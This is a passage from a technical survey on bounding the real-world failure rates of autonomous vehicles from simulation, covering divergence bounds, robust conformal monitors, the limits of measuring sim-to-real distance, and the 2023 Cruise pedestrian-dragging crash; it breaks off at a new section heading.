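A simple model shows why the higher powers matter. Suppose a crash depends on only one quantity, such as how abruptly the driver ahead brakes. In the simulator, this quantity follows a bell curve, and the car crashes whenever the quantity is more than 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, which happens once in 100 million scenarios. The simulator could be wrong because real drivers brake harder on average, by 0.14 standard deviations, or because they have the same average but a 10% wider spread. Both errors have a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. The table gives failures per 100 million scenarios. Its limits use the formula of Atar and colleagues for the Rényi divergence between bell curves, with the order that gives the lowest limit.

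| Error in the simulator | True real failures | Limit from KL | Limit from Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too low by 0.14 standard deviations | 2.2 | 96,000 | 2.3 |
| Spread too narrow by a tenth | 17 | 93,000 | 34 |

The KL divergence is nearly the same for both errors, although one makes crashes about eight times as common as the other does. The Rényi limits are close to the true rates in both cases. For this reason, *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends Rényi divergences for describing uncertainty about the tails of a distribution.

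Rényi limits require the tails of the simulator's distribution to be heavy enough. For the wider bell curve, the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above about 5.8, so the developer cannot use order 10. *Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (Atar, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2020) applies the bounds to queues. Engineers often assume that service times are exponentially distributed because the mathematics is easier, but a detailed study of call centres found that a lognormal distribution fit them well. Very long calls are so much more common under a lognormal distribution that its Rényi divergence from any exponential distribution is infinite at every order above 1, although its KL divergence is finite. A simulator with too few extreme manoeuvres could have the same problem.

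Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use related mathematics to find out which errors in a model matter. They ask by what fraction a rare event's probability changes when one parameter of the model changes slightly. The standard answer, from the Cramér–Rao inequality, grows like 1/√q, just as the relative penalty in the chi-squared bound does, and they call it "rather useless" for rare events. Their replacement is the smallest value over α > 0 of

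[H(α) + ln(1/q)] / α

where H(α) is the logarithm of the average of exp(α × score), and the score is the rate at which the log-probability of a scenario changes with the parameter. For the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the result is √(2 ln(1/q)). At a rate of 1 in 100 million this equals 6.1, so an error of 0.01 standard deviations in the mean changes the failure rate by about 6% at most. The Cramér–Rao bound gives 10,000 instead of 6.1, and the true value for the crash threshold above is 5.8. The limit holds for every event with a probability of at least q, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which scenarios make the policy fail.

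### Capping the likelihood ratio

The simplest multiplicative bound assumes that no scenario is more than M times as common on the road as in the simulator. Every scenario then contributes at most M times as much to the real failure rate as to the simulated one, so

R(P_real) ≤ M × R(P_sim)

In the merging example, the largest ratio is 2, for sharp cut-ins, so the real failure rate is at most 2 × 0.49% = 0.98%, just above the true 0.9%. With the binomial limit of 0.63%, the developer could certify a failure rate of at most 1.26% by multiplying, compared with 2.63% by adding the total variation. If the car had no collisions in 10,000 ordinary runs, the multiplicative limit would be 0.06% and the additive one 2.03%.

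A cap also makes adversarial tests far more informative. The developer can compute the largest ratio of a scenario's prior probability to its probability under the adversary. In the example, this is 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, for cars that stay in their lane. Multiplying this by the cap of 2 shows that any scenario is at most 3.6 times as likely on the real road as under the adversary. A policy with no collisions in 10,000 adversarial runs then has a real failure rate of at most 0.11%, whereas the additive bound gave a limit of 42% for the same result. The multiplicative limit can fall below the measured rate, because the cap only has to cover scenarios in which the policy can fail. If the developer can prove that the car never hits a vehicle that stays in its lane, the largest remaining ratio of road probability to adversary probability is 0.10/0.30, or a third. The 8.3% failure rate against the adversary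 then implies a real rate of at most 2.8%.

This table compares the bounds. The last two columns give the largest possible number of real failures per 100 million scenarios under each bound, first for a policy that fails 10,000 times per 100 million in simulation, then for one that fails once.

| Assumption | Limit on the real failure rate | Simulated: 10,000 | Simulated: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 0.01, using Pinsker | q + √(KL/2) | 7.1 million | 7.1 million |
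| KL at most 0.01, exact inversion | largest p allowed | 380,000 | 96,000 |
| χ² at most 0.01 | q + √(χ² × q(1 − q)) | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Order-10 Rényi at most 0.01 | q^0.9 × exp(0.09) | 27,000 | 6.9 |
| No likelihood ratio above 2 | 2q | 20,000 | 2 |

Exact inversion needs no stronger assumption than Pinsker's inequality, so there is no reason to use the latter when a computer is available. The chi-squared assumption is stronger, since a χ² of at most 0.01 guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.01 but not the reverse. Assumptions further down the table require the developer to make increasingly strong claims about rare scenarios, and a cap must hold for every scenario in which the policy can fail.

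In return, a cap requires much less accuracy about common scenarios. A cap of 2 means that no kind of encounter is more than twice as common in reality as in simulation. Half of all real encounters could still differ from the simulated mix, since this cap permits a total variation of up to 0.5 and a KL divergence of up to 0.69 nats. However, a developer who assumes a cap has to justify an assumption about how often dangerous behaviour occurs, and recorded driving has the least data on that.

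Long scenarios make a cap harder to justify, because ratios multiply over independent parts. In the earlier example with 100 nearly even choices, the ratio is at most 1.02 for one choice but can reach 7.4 for all 100 together. Rényi divergences, like KL divergences, add up over independent parts, and at order 30 the total here is 0.019. If a policy fails once per 100 million simulated scenarios, the Rényi limit is 3.2 real failures per 100 million, compared with 7.4 under the cap. A Rényi limit may be the better choice when a simulator has many small, independent errors.

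Even with a multiplicative bound, certifying a very low failure rate takes many simulated runs. To certify a real rate of 1 in 100 million with a cap of 2, the developer must show that the simulated rate is at most 1 in 200 million. Plain simulation would need about 600 million runs without a failure to show this. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible, whereas no number of runs would be enough with a total variation penalty above 10⁻⁸.

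### Robust conformal prediction

Engineers already use this kind of correction in monitors that predict, during a run, whether it will end safely. These monitors rely on conformal prediction, which gives any predictor a guaranteed margin of error. The developer runs the system K times, records how far off each prediction was, and sorts these errors, called scores, from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same distribution, there is at most a probability δ that its score will exceed the one ranked (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

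The guarantee fails if deployment differs from the simulator. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extended it to every distribution whose f-divergence from the original is at most a chosen limit. An f-divergence is the average of f(L) over the original distribution, where L is the likelihood ratio of the new distribution to the original and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. f(z) = z ln z gives KL divergence, (z − 1)² gives chi-squared and ½|z − 1| gives total variation.

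Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, applied the extension to safety monitors. The correction depends on a function g. If an event has probability β in the simulator, g(β) is the lowest probability it could have in deployment when the f-divergence is at most ε:

g(β) = smallest z such that β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε

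For KL divergence, the left side of this condition is the same two-outcome formula as in exact inversion, except that g gives the lowest probability of a good outcome instead of the highest probability of a bad one. For total variation, the solution is g(β) = max(0, β − ε), so to keep 80% coverage after a shift of ε, the developer must aim for 80% plus ε in simulation.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted the height of a simulated F-16, which had to stay at or above 60 feet. They took one simulated flight and added random noise to the height at every time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the calibration flights and 3.5 feet for the "deployed" ones. A neural network used the flight up to time step 100 to predict the next five steps. With 2,000 calibration flights, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.142, the correction raises the margin of error from the 1,601st smallest score to the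 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the corrected method achieved the intended 80% coverage, while the uncorrected method covered less than 80%.

Zhao and colleagues obtained the value 0.142 by generating 1,000 flights from each distribution, computing their scores, fitting a smooth curve to each set of scores and measuring the total variation between the curves. The total variation between whole flights is much larger, at least 0.46, because the noise is independent at each time step. Their theorem assumes a limit on the distance between whole flights, although its proof needs only a limit on the distance between scores. With 0.46 in place of 0.142, the method would give no finite margin, because the margin for total variation is infinite whenever ε is at least δ.

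The other experiment simulated a Franka robot arm that had to pick up a small box, move it slowly past a human inspector and put it down. In the simulated deployment, the 20-centimetre square of possible starting positions for the box was shifted by 1 centimetre along both axes. The total variation between the two sets of starting positions is about 0.10. The estimated distances between scores were 0.051 for one version of the monitor and 0.076 for two others that also indicate which part of the requirement is at risk. About a tenth of the shifted starting positions lie outside the original square, so the KL, chi-squared and Rényi divergences would all be infinite, no cap on the likelihood ratio would hold, and only the total variation correction still works.

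Both estimates of ε required hundreds of runs from the deployment distribution. A developer who had 800 such runs could calibrate the monitor on them directly and would need no correction. Zhao and colleagues say they estimated the shift only to validate their algorithms, and that in practice ε can serve as a tuning parameter, as in robust control. The guarantee then depends on a number the user picked. Their estimates also have no confidence limits, so even in the experiments ε is not a certified upper bound.

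Small physical changes can produce large values of ε. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lowered the reference speed of a simulated drone swarm from 6 to 5.9. For a monitor of one drone in a swarm of five, the estimated ε was 0.172. With δ = 0.2 and 500 calibration runs, this changes the margin from the 401st smallest score to the 487th, so it depends on the most extreme few percent of the runs.

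All of these monitors allow a miss in at least one run out of five. For an allowed miss rate of 1 in 100 million, the total variation would have to be below 10⁻⁸, as for the failure rates at the start of this section. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, face the same restriction when they compute regions that a deployed system should stay inside, and they also leave the user to specify the size of the shift. A limit on KL divergence always gives a finite margin but requires far more data. With a KL divergence of 0.01 and an allowed miss rate of 0.00096, the simulated miss rate must be 1 in 100 million, which takes about 100 million calibration runs.

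Later work tries to make the correction less severe. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses robust conformal prediction for safe planning, describes an alternative based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. This distance allows every score to move slightly and a small share of scores to change arbitrarily. It suits a simulator whose scores are all slightly wrong, which total variation can treat as a complete mismatch. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the outcome for a given input. In driving, these correspond to a wrong mix of scenarios and a wrong outcome within a scenario. A developer who can measure the change in the mix can correct for it directly and apply the worst-case allowance only to the outcomes.

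## Can the distance between simulator and reality be measured?

A certificate needs an upper limit on the distance between simulated and real traffic, but most tools for comparing two datasets give only lower limits. Without further assumptions, an upper limit small enough to certify rare failures requires at least about as much real data as testing the car directly, and no amount of data is enough if scenarios include continuous quantities such as speeds and gaps.

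### What a classifier can prove

A developer can check a simulator by training a classifier to tell its scenarios from recorded ones. Let A be the set of scenarios that the classifier labels as real. Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its success rates on real and simulated scenarios, ½ [P_real(A) + 1 − P_prior(A)]. Rearranging gives

2a − 1 = P_real(A) − P_prior(A) ≤ TV(P_real, P_prior)

The inequality holds because total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, and A is one event. So if a classifier has a balanced accuracy of 75%, the total variation is at least 0.5. For the best possible classifier, the two sides of the inequality are equal. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to estimate the distance between real and synthetic data.

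In the merging example, the best classifier labels an encounter as real whenever the second car leaves its lane. It correctly labels 12% of real encounters and 90% of simulated ones, so its balanced accuracy is 51%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the total variation is 0.02. With about 1,300 test encounters of each kind, the developer would still have only a 50% chance of showing that the classifier beats guessing.

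The developer must measure the classifier's accuracy on scenarios it did not see in training and allow for the size of that test set. If the classifier correctly labels 75% of 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated scenarios, the total variation distance is at least 0.44 with 95% confidence. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) constructs lower bounds of this kind, including for samples of unequal size. These bounds give a minimum distance between two distributions, whereas an ordinary test shows only whether they differ.

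A lower limit on the total variation can rule out a useful certificate. If the total variation is at least 0.44, adding it to the simulated failure rate gives an upper limit of at least 44% on the real failure rate. This can easily happen when scenarios contain fine detail. A classifier may be able to tell nearly every rendered camera image from a real one by its texture, which puts the total variation close to 1 even if the texture has no effect on the driving. The developer can remove such details from the comparison, but has to justify the claim that they don't matter.

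A classifier's failure to tell simulated scenarios from real ones doesn't prove that the simulator matches reality, because the classifier may be too weak or the difference too rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real scenarios is of a kind the simulator never produces, and everything else matches. The best possible classifier then has a balanced accuracy of 50.005%. In the analysis by Tao and colleagues, the error guarantee for Gaussian distributions is also weakest when the two distributions are close, which is when a certificate would be useful.

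### How many recordings an upper limit needs

In one possible world, real traffic matches the simulator exactly, so the total variation between road and simulator is 0. In another, a share ε of real scenarios belongs to a kind the simulator never produces, in which the car always crashes. The remaining scenarios match the simulator, so the total variation is ε.

If a developer records n real scenarios in the world with new crashes, the probability that none of them shows a new crash is (1 − ε)^n, which is about 37% when ε = 1/n. Recordings without a new crash look exactly like recordings from the matching world. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use the same kind of mixture to prove a related result about KL divergence.

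Suppose a formula calculates an upper limit on total variation from recordings, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the real world is like. In the world with new crashes, the limit can be below ε at most 5% of the time. In that world, 37% of the sets of recordings show no new crash, so at most 0.05/0.37, or 14%, of these can give a limit below ε. The matching world produces the same sets with the same relative frequencies, so even if the simulator is perfect, the limit must be 1/n or higher at least 86% of the time. With 10,000 recordings, the limit will rarely be below 0.01%, and a limit of 1 in 100 million needs on the order of 100 million recordings.

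The distance is much harder to bound for continuous scenarios. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that any assumption-free 95% upper limit on total variation must equal 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds for any number of samples, even if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose real gaps between cars could take only a trillion equally likely values, all drawn at random beforehand from the simulator's distribution. If that distribution is continuous, it assigns zero probability to this set of values, so the total variation distance is 1. Yet 10,000 recorded gaps would look just like simulated ones unless a value repeated, which has a probability of about 1 in 20,000. This is an implausible model of traffic, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the real distribution.

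Sorting scenarios into a finite number K of kinds avoids this problem. Hore and Barber cite earlier results that estimating the total variation then takes more than about K/log K samples from each distribution. Testing whether the distributions are identical or a fixed distance apart takes about K^(2/3). If a scenario has ten features with ten possible values each, K is 10 billion. Detecting a difference would then take on the order of 5 million recordings, and estimating its size would take about 400 million. Sorting also hides any difference within a kind. If the simulator produces the right number of "sharp cut-ins" but makes them all slightly too gentle, the sorted data won't show the difference.

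### Comparison with direct testing

If n independent real trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, as with simulated runs. A developer who instead measures the distance between simulator and reality cannot expect an upper limit on that distance much below 1/n, and must still add the simulated failure rate. Even if the developer knew that new crashes were the simulator's only possible error, seeing none in n recordings would limit their share to 3/n, the same limit as direct testing. For rare failures, measuring the total variation therefore saves no real data unless the developer can justify stronger assumptions about how the distributions differ.

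The amount of data is large either way. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the work of Kalra and Paddock, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated in 2016 that the test fleets of the time would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive the distances such tests require. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered nearly 275 million miles, but they did so in service and over years of software updates, so the total doesn't show that a developer could test a new version this way before releasing it.

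Measuring the distance has two practical advantages over direct testing. Human drivers can make the recordings, so nobody has to risk a crash with an untested policy. The distribution of scenarios also does not depend on the policy, so the same recordings can be reused after every software update, whereas a direct test has to be repeated. But we can use the recordings to check only the simulator's mix of scenarios, not the outcomes within them.

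### KL divergence is harder still

A finite upper limit on KL(P_real‖P_prior) would justify a trust region, but recordings alone cannot establish that limit. The divergence is infinite if any share ε of real scenarios, however small, falls outside the simulator's support. When ε is small enough, the recordings will almost always look the same as if the simulator were perfect. A 95% upper limit that relies on no assumptions must therefore be infinite at least 95% of the time, even for a perfect simulator.

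Having only a few possible scenarios does not guarantee a reliable estimate of KL divergence. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that any estimator has infinite worst-case error even with only two possible outcomes. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value over all pairs of distributions on a finite list. Both papers then assume a cap on the likelihood ratio, as in the previous section.

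With a cap of u and K kinds of scenario, the worst-case error approaches zero when the developer has far more than K/ln K real samples and uK/ln K simulated ones. For a million kinds and a cap of 2, these thresholds are on the order of 70,000 and 140,000. But a developer who can justify a cap of 2 can bound the real failure rate by doubling the simulated one, without estimating the KL divergence.

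Sample size also limits lower bounds on KL divergence. McAllester and Stratos prove that no assumption-free lower bound from n samples can reliably exceed ln n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. This limit matters less for certificates, because Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation once KL divergence reaches 2 nats.

### Blurring the scenarios

Hore and Barber suggest a weaker distance that data can bound. It adds random noise of a chosen size h to every scenario from both distributions, and then takes the total variation between the results. With n real and m simulated scenarios, a valid 95% upper limit on this blurred distance is the blurred distance between the two samples plus

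√(1.5 × (1/n + 1/m))

With 10,000 real scenarios and any number of simulated ones, this extra term is at least 0.012. It shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of real scenarios, so reducing it to 1 in 100 million would take about 15 quadrillion of them. Bounding the failure rate at that level by direct testing would take 300 million trials without a failure.

The failure rate in blurred real traffic is at most the failure rate in blurred simulated traffic plus the distance between the two blurred distributions. To apply this limit to unblurred real traffic, the developer must assume that the noise hardly changes how often the policy fails. That is plausible if the noise moves each vehicle by a few centimetres, but doubtful if it moves them by several metres.

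The noise also has to be large enough for the samples to overlap. If it is too small, the blurred distance between the samples is close to 1 even when both come from the same distribution. The range of useful noise levels becomes narrow once a scenario contains many more independent quantities than the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 9 for 10,000 samples. A traffic scene with dozens of vehicles can easily have more, though strong correlations between vehicles would make the problem easier by reducing the number of quantities that vary independently.

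### What realism scores establish

Developers of traffic simulators often report realism scores, which typically compare statistics such as speeds, gaps and braking in simulated and recorded traffic. Tao and colleagues describe a similar practice for synthetic data in general, where most checks compare one variable at a time or look at correlations because distances in high dimensions are hard to estimate.

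Comparing event rates can prove that a simulator is wrong. If hard braking occurs in 5% of real scenarios and 3% of simulated ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.02, apart from sampling error. But matching rates give a lower bound of zero, which holds for any two distributions, so they can't prove that the simulator is accurate.

Suppose that in both the simulator and the real world, the car ahead is very close in 10% of scenarios and brakes hard in 10%. In the simulator these events are independent, so they coincide in 1% of scenarios, but on the road they coincide in 5%. The two individual frequencies match, but the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.08. If the tested car crashes half the time when the events coincide and never otherwise, its failure rate is 0.5% in simulation and 2.5% on the road. A correlation plot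 would reveal this mismatch, but it can miss one that involves three or more variables, because their pairwise correlations can all match.

Averaging over many scenes also hides rare errors. If a score runs from 0 to 1 and the simulator gets 1 scene in 10,000 completely wrong, the average falls by at most 0.0001. Realism scores are useful for ranking simulators and for noticing when an update makes one worse, but a score of 0.95 does not mean the total variation is 0.05, and developers cannot use the score as a penalty in a certificate.

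### Comparing costs instead of scenarios

Since whole distributions are hard to compare, several methods compare only what the developer needs to know. Vincent and colleagues compare the distributions of a run's total cost. Their distance is the smallest α such that, for every threshold, the probability that the cost exceeds it is at most α higher in reality than in simulation. The distance is one-sided, so it does not increase when the real system does better than its simulation.

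Simulator error can weaken a guarantee considerably. Suppose a developer uses 100 simulated runs to find a limit on the 70th percentile of the cost, with 80% confidence. If the real costs are shifted by α = 0.05, the formula of Vincent and colleagues guarantees only about 45% confidence. The developer can restore the 80% by using the limit for the 75th percentile.

For a yes-or-no failure, α limits how far the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one, which is almost what the certificate is supposed to establish. The assumption is more useful for continuous costs, where a single α covers every threshold as well as the average cost.

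This distance compares only one number per run, so unlike total variation, it has an upper limit that requires no assumptions. With n real runs of the tested policy, a standard inequality gives a 95% limit that exceeds the observed distance by √(1.5/n), or 0.039 for 1,000 runs. But if none of those 1,000 runs fails, the developer can conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.3% without using the simulator. Methods that combine real and simulated outcomes can use such runs more efficiently. Vincent and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, so they did not measure α on a physical robot.

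### Testing the components separately

A car manufacturer may have test data for the sensors, controllers and brakes long before anyone can drive the complete vehicle. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses such data to bound the failure rate of the whole system. The method requires real input and output measurements for each component, but no real test of the components working together.

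The method starts from an upper limit on the distance between real and simulated inputs to the first component. It then reweights that component's real test results to move the outputs as far as possible from the simulated outputs while keeping the inputs within the limit. The resulting distance becomes the limit for the next component's inputs, and so on through the system. Finally, the method finds the highest failure rate compatible with the limit on the final output.

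Reeb and colleagues point out that total variation cannot be estimated reliably from samples, so they use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. It compares the averages of smooth functions of the data, and its sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Their guarantee assumes that the component tests cover every kind of input that can occur in use, because reweighting the tests cannot show how the component would handle an input missing from them.

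The experiments covered eight benchmark problems with a true failure rate of 1%, each run five times with accurate and inaccurate models and inputs. They compared the new method with an ordinary binomial limit from simulation alone, and with a method that uses a second model to estimate the simulator's error. The table gives the share of limits that were too low, and the range of the new method's average limits.

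| Simulated inputs | Component models | Too low: new method | Too low: binomial limit | Too low: second model | Average limits of new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | accurate | 5% | 0% | 17.5% | 1.1% to 36% |
| accurate | inaccurate | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 1.8% to 36% |
| biased | accurate | 0% | 67.5% | 70% | 13% to 93% |
| biased | inaccurate | 0% | 67.5% | 75% | 14% to 93% |

The two rival methods were often wrong because neither allows for a difference between simulated and real inputs. The new method was nearly always right, but even with a perfect simulation it sometimes gave a limit 36 times the true failure rate. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are higher than safety applications typically require, and suggest using them as a check before expensive road tests. The benchmarks have at most 16 input variables, and the method does not yet handle feedback,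 which is constant in a car because its steering changes what its sensors detect next.

### Errors in outcomes across scenarios

A simulator may predict most situations well and a few very badly. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how a simulator's error varies across scenarios. A point on their curve might show that the error is at most 0.1 in 90% of scenarios. They compare the simulator with reality within each scenario, so the curve measures errors in the simulated outcomes but not errors in how often each scenario occurs.

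For each scenario in a sample, they collect several real outcomes and compute a confidence interval for the real average. The value in that interval furthest from the simulator's prediction gives a cautious estimate of the error. Sorting these estimates produces the curve. Because some intervals miss the true value, they read the curve at a slightly higher percentile. If the intervals contain the true value 87% of the time on average, the error bound for 90% of scenarios is the 91.3rd percentile of the estimates.

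The method makes no assumptions about how the simulator works, but future scenarios must come from the same distribution as the sample. The method also needs more than one real outcome per scenario. If each scenario has only one yes-or-no outcome, a car that fails half the time in every scenario looks the same as one that always fails in half the scenarios and never in the others. Traffic rarely repeats a scenario exactly, so a developer would have to stage repeated tests on a closed track.

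Lin and colleagues tested the method on opinion surveys, using language models to simulate human respondents. They used 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with up to 500 human answers and 200 answers from each of four models per question. All four models did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions, but were far off on some of the rest. GPT-4o had the most consistent errors.

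With 235 scenarios and 95% confidence, the guarantee loses about 10.5 percentage points of coverage, so it can cover at most 89.5% of scenarios and gives no limit for the worst tenth. The loss shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so reducing it to 0.1 points would take more than two million scenarios. If a car fails in 1 scenario out of 10,000, all of its failures could be among the scenarios that the curve doesn't cover.

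### Errors in a robot's motion

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured how far physical robots deviate from a simple model of their motion. They put a robot in a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state a moment later with the model's prediction. They used the largest error in N such trials as the estimated gap. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new random trial exceeds this gap is at most about 3/N, the same limit that N tests without a failure place on a failure rate.

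The researchers measured the gap in 600 trials of small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and 100 trials of a four-legged robot. With 95% confidence, the gap in a random trial is no larger than the measured one at least 99.5% of the time for the wheeled robots and 97% for the four-legged one. They added random disturbances up to the size of the gap to the model and searched for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated runs, also with 95% confidence. These controllers steered the physical robots around obstacles to their goals in all 40 tests of the wheeled robots and all 10 of the four-legged one.

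The successful tests alone only bound the failure rates at 7% and 26%, with 95% confidence. The measured gap doesn't give a stronger guarantee for a complete run, because it covers one step of the model and a run can have up to 200. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, 63% of 200-step runs will contain at least one step that does. The positions and commands in a real run may also differ from the random ones used in the trials.

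The simulated disturbances are also random and independent at each step, so they partly cancel out, but a misaligned wheel could push a real robot left at every step. Each push might be well within the measured gap, but after 200 steps the robot would be much further off course than in almost any simulated run.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the gap depend on the robot's state and command, so the controller has to be cautious only where the model is poor. They also allow for randomness, because a controller from an earlier method that ignored it collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. However, their gap is between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They assume the simulator is close to reality, so the guarantee does not cover the simulator's errors.

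## What if real events lie outside anything the simulator can produce?

Some real scenarios never occur in a given simulator. The recordings behind its traffic model may contain no example of them, or the simulator may have no way to represent them. A simulator that treats other road users as rectangles moving on dry asphalt cannot produce a flooded street. We cannot learn how the car handles such scenarios by running more simulations, so an upper bound on the real failure rate that relies on simulation cannot be lower than the total probability of these scenarios on the road.

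### The part that simulation cannot test

Let ε be the probability that a real scenario lies outside the support of the prior. The real failure rate then has two parts:

R(P_real) = (1 − ε) × R_inside + ε × R_outside

R_inside is the failure rate in real scenarios that the simulator can produce, and R_outside is the rate in all the others. Simulated tests can help to limit R_inside. They give no information about R_outside, which could be as high as 1, so the limit becomes

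R(P_real) ≤ (1 − ε) × R_inside + ε

Suppose a policy fails in one in a million simulated scenarios, and one in a thousand real scenarios is of a kind the simulator never produces. Even if the simulator reproduces the mix of all other scenarios exactly, the upper bound on the policy's real failure rate is 0.001001, about a thousand times the simulated rate. Improving the policy until it never fails in simulation lowers the bound only to 0.001.

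It is pessimistic to assume that the car fails in every situation the simulator can't produce, since a cautious driver copes with many things it has never seen. But even if the car failed in only 1% of these situations, they would cause ten times as many real failures as the situations the simulator can produce.

A justified upper bound on total variation already accounts for these scenarios, because the total variation is at least ε. In this example, the total variation is exactly 0.001.

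In practice, the edge of the support has limited importance, because an event inside it can still be too rare to appear in tests. Many traffic generators draw positions from bell curves, which give every path some probability. Suppose a certain kind of crash has a probability of one in a trillion in the simulator and one in a million on the road. Developers will almost certainly never see it in a test. It also adds only about 0.000014 nats to KL(P_real‖P_prior), so a small KL divergence does not rule out such a mismatch.

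A developer can allow for such cases by treating a scenario as outside if it is more than M times as common on the road as in the simulator. If these scenarios have a total real probability of ε_M, then

R(P_real) ≤ M × R(P_prior) + ε_M

This bound combines the capped likelihood ratio from the section on rare failures with an allowance for scenarios whose ratio exceeds the cap. With M = 2 and ε_M = 0.001, the bound is 0.001002.

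### The direction of the KL divergence

ADV-0 penalises KL(P_adv‖P_prior), and a small value shows only that the adversary keeps to events the prior can produce. A trust region that contains real traffic needs a finite limit on KL(P_real‖P_prior), but this divergence is infinite whenever ε > 0, meaning that some real events are impossible under the prior. In the example above, real traffic differs from the prior by a total variation of only 0.001, yet it lies outside a trust region of any finite radius. The ADV-0 paper avoids this problem by assuming that what it calls "out-of-domain anomalies" are excluded.

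The divergence is finite when its arguments are reversed. In the example, each simulated scenario is 0.999 times as likely on the road as in the simulator, so KL(P_prior‖P_real) is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to 0.022. A developer could define a trust region in this direction. A radius of ρ would allow real traffic to have up to 1 − exp(−ρ) of its probability outside the prior's support, which is about 0.5% for ρ = 0.005. However, an adversary that reweights the prior could not find the worst case in this region, because it cannot produce scenarios outside that support.

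*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that fine-tuning improves the adversary's coverage of rare events. The share of its paths in rare groups of movements rose from 14% to 25%, and the share with a critically short time to collision rose from 54% to 69%. This progress is useful, but it is limited to movements that a traffic model can represent and does not extend to events that require something other than a new vehicle path.

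A realism penalty also means that a scenario that is extremely rare under the prior stays rare even for the ideal adversary. With τ = 0.12, as in the merging example, that adversary makes a scenario at most about 4,000 times as common, so one with a prior probability of one in a trillion would appear at most about four times in a billion tests.

Weakening the penalty lets the adversary move further from the prior, but it also admits traffic that could never happen. The prior cannot separate impossible scenarios from rare ones, because either kind may be missing from the recordings. Engineers face the same difficulty when they choose by hand which scenarios to test.

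### A pedestrian thrown from the next lane

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The driverless car hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved to leave the traffic lane instead of staying stopped.

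*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other vehicle were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not consider that possibility. The software then lost track of the pedestrian for most of the last two seconds. Braking as soon as she entered the car's lane would have avoided the impact, but the car sped up slightly. Cruise staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have been expected to track her.

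The event was rare, but perhaps not rare enough to ignore. Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even the lower rate, one per 100 million miles, is close to the rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse in Waymo's record. Collisions with a risk of serious injury are a broader category than those that actually cause one, but a single unusual kind of collision could evidently matter in a safety record this good.

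Public records do not establish whether Cruise had simulated anything like the crash beforehand. Afterward, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations of comparable circumstances, so its simulator could represent something similar once engineers knew what to look for. The recall report gives no information about earlier tests. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, but the firm left the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes to engineering experts. The technical report is heavily redacted in places. We know that the event surprised the company's staff, but not whether it was outside the simulator's support.

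Many simulators would not have shown the dragging even if they had produced the impact. An ADV-0 scene, for example, ends at the first crash, so it cannot show what a car does with a person underneath it. A developer would see the collision but not the manoeuvre that made the injuries much worse.

### A truck facing the wrong way

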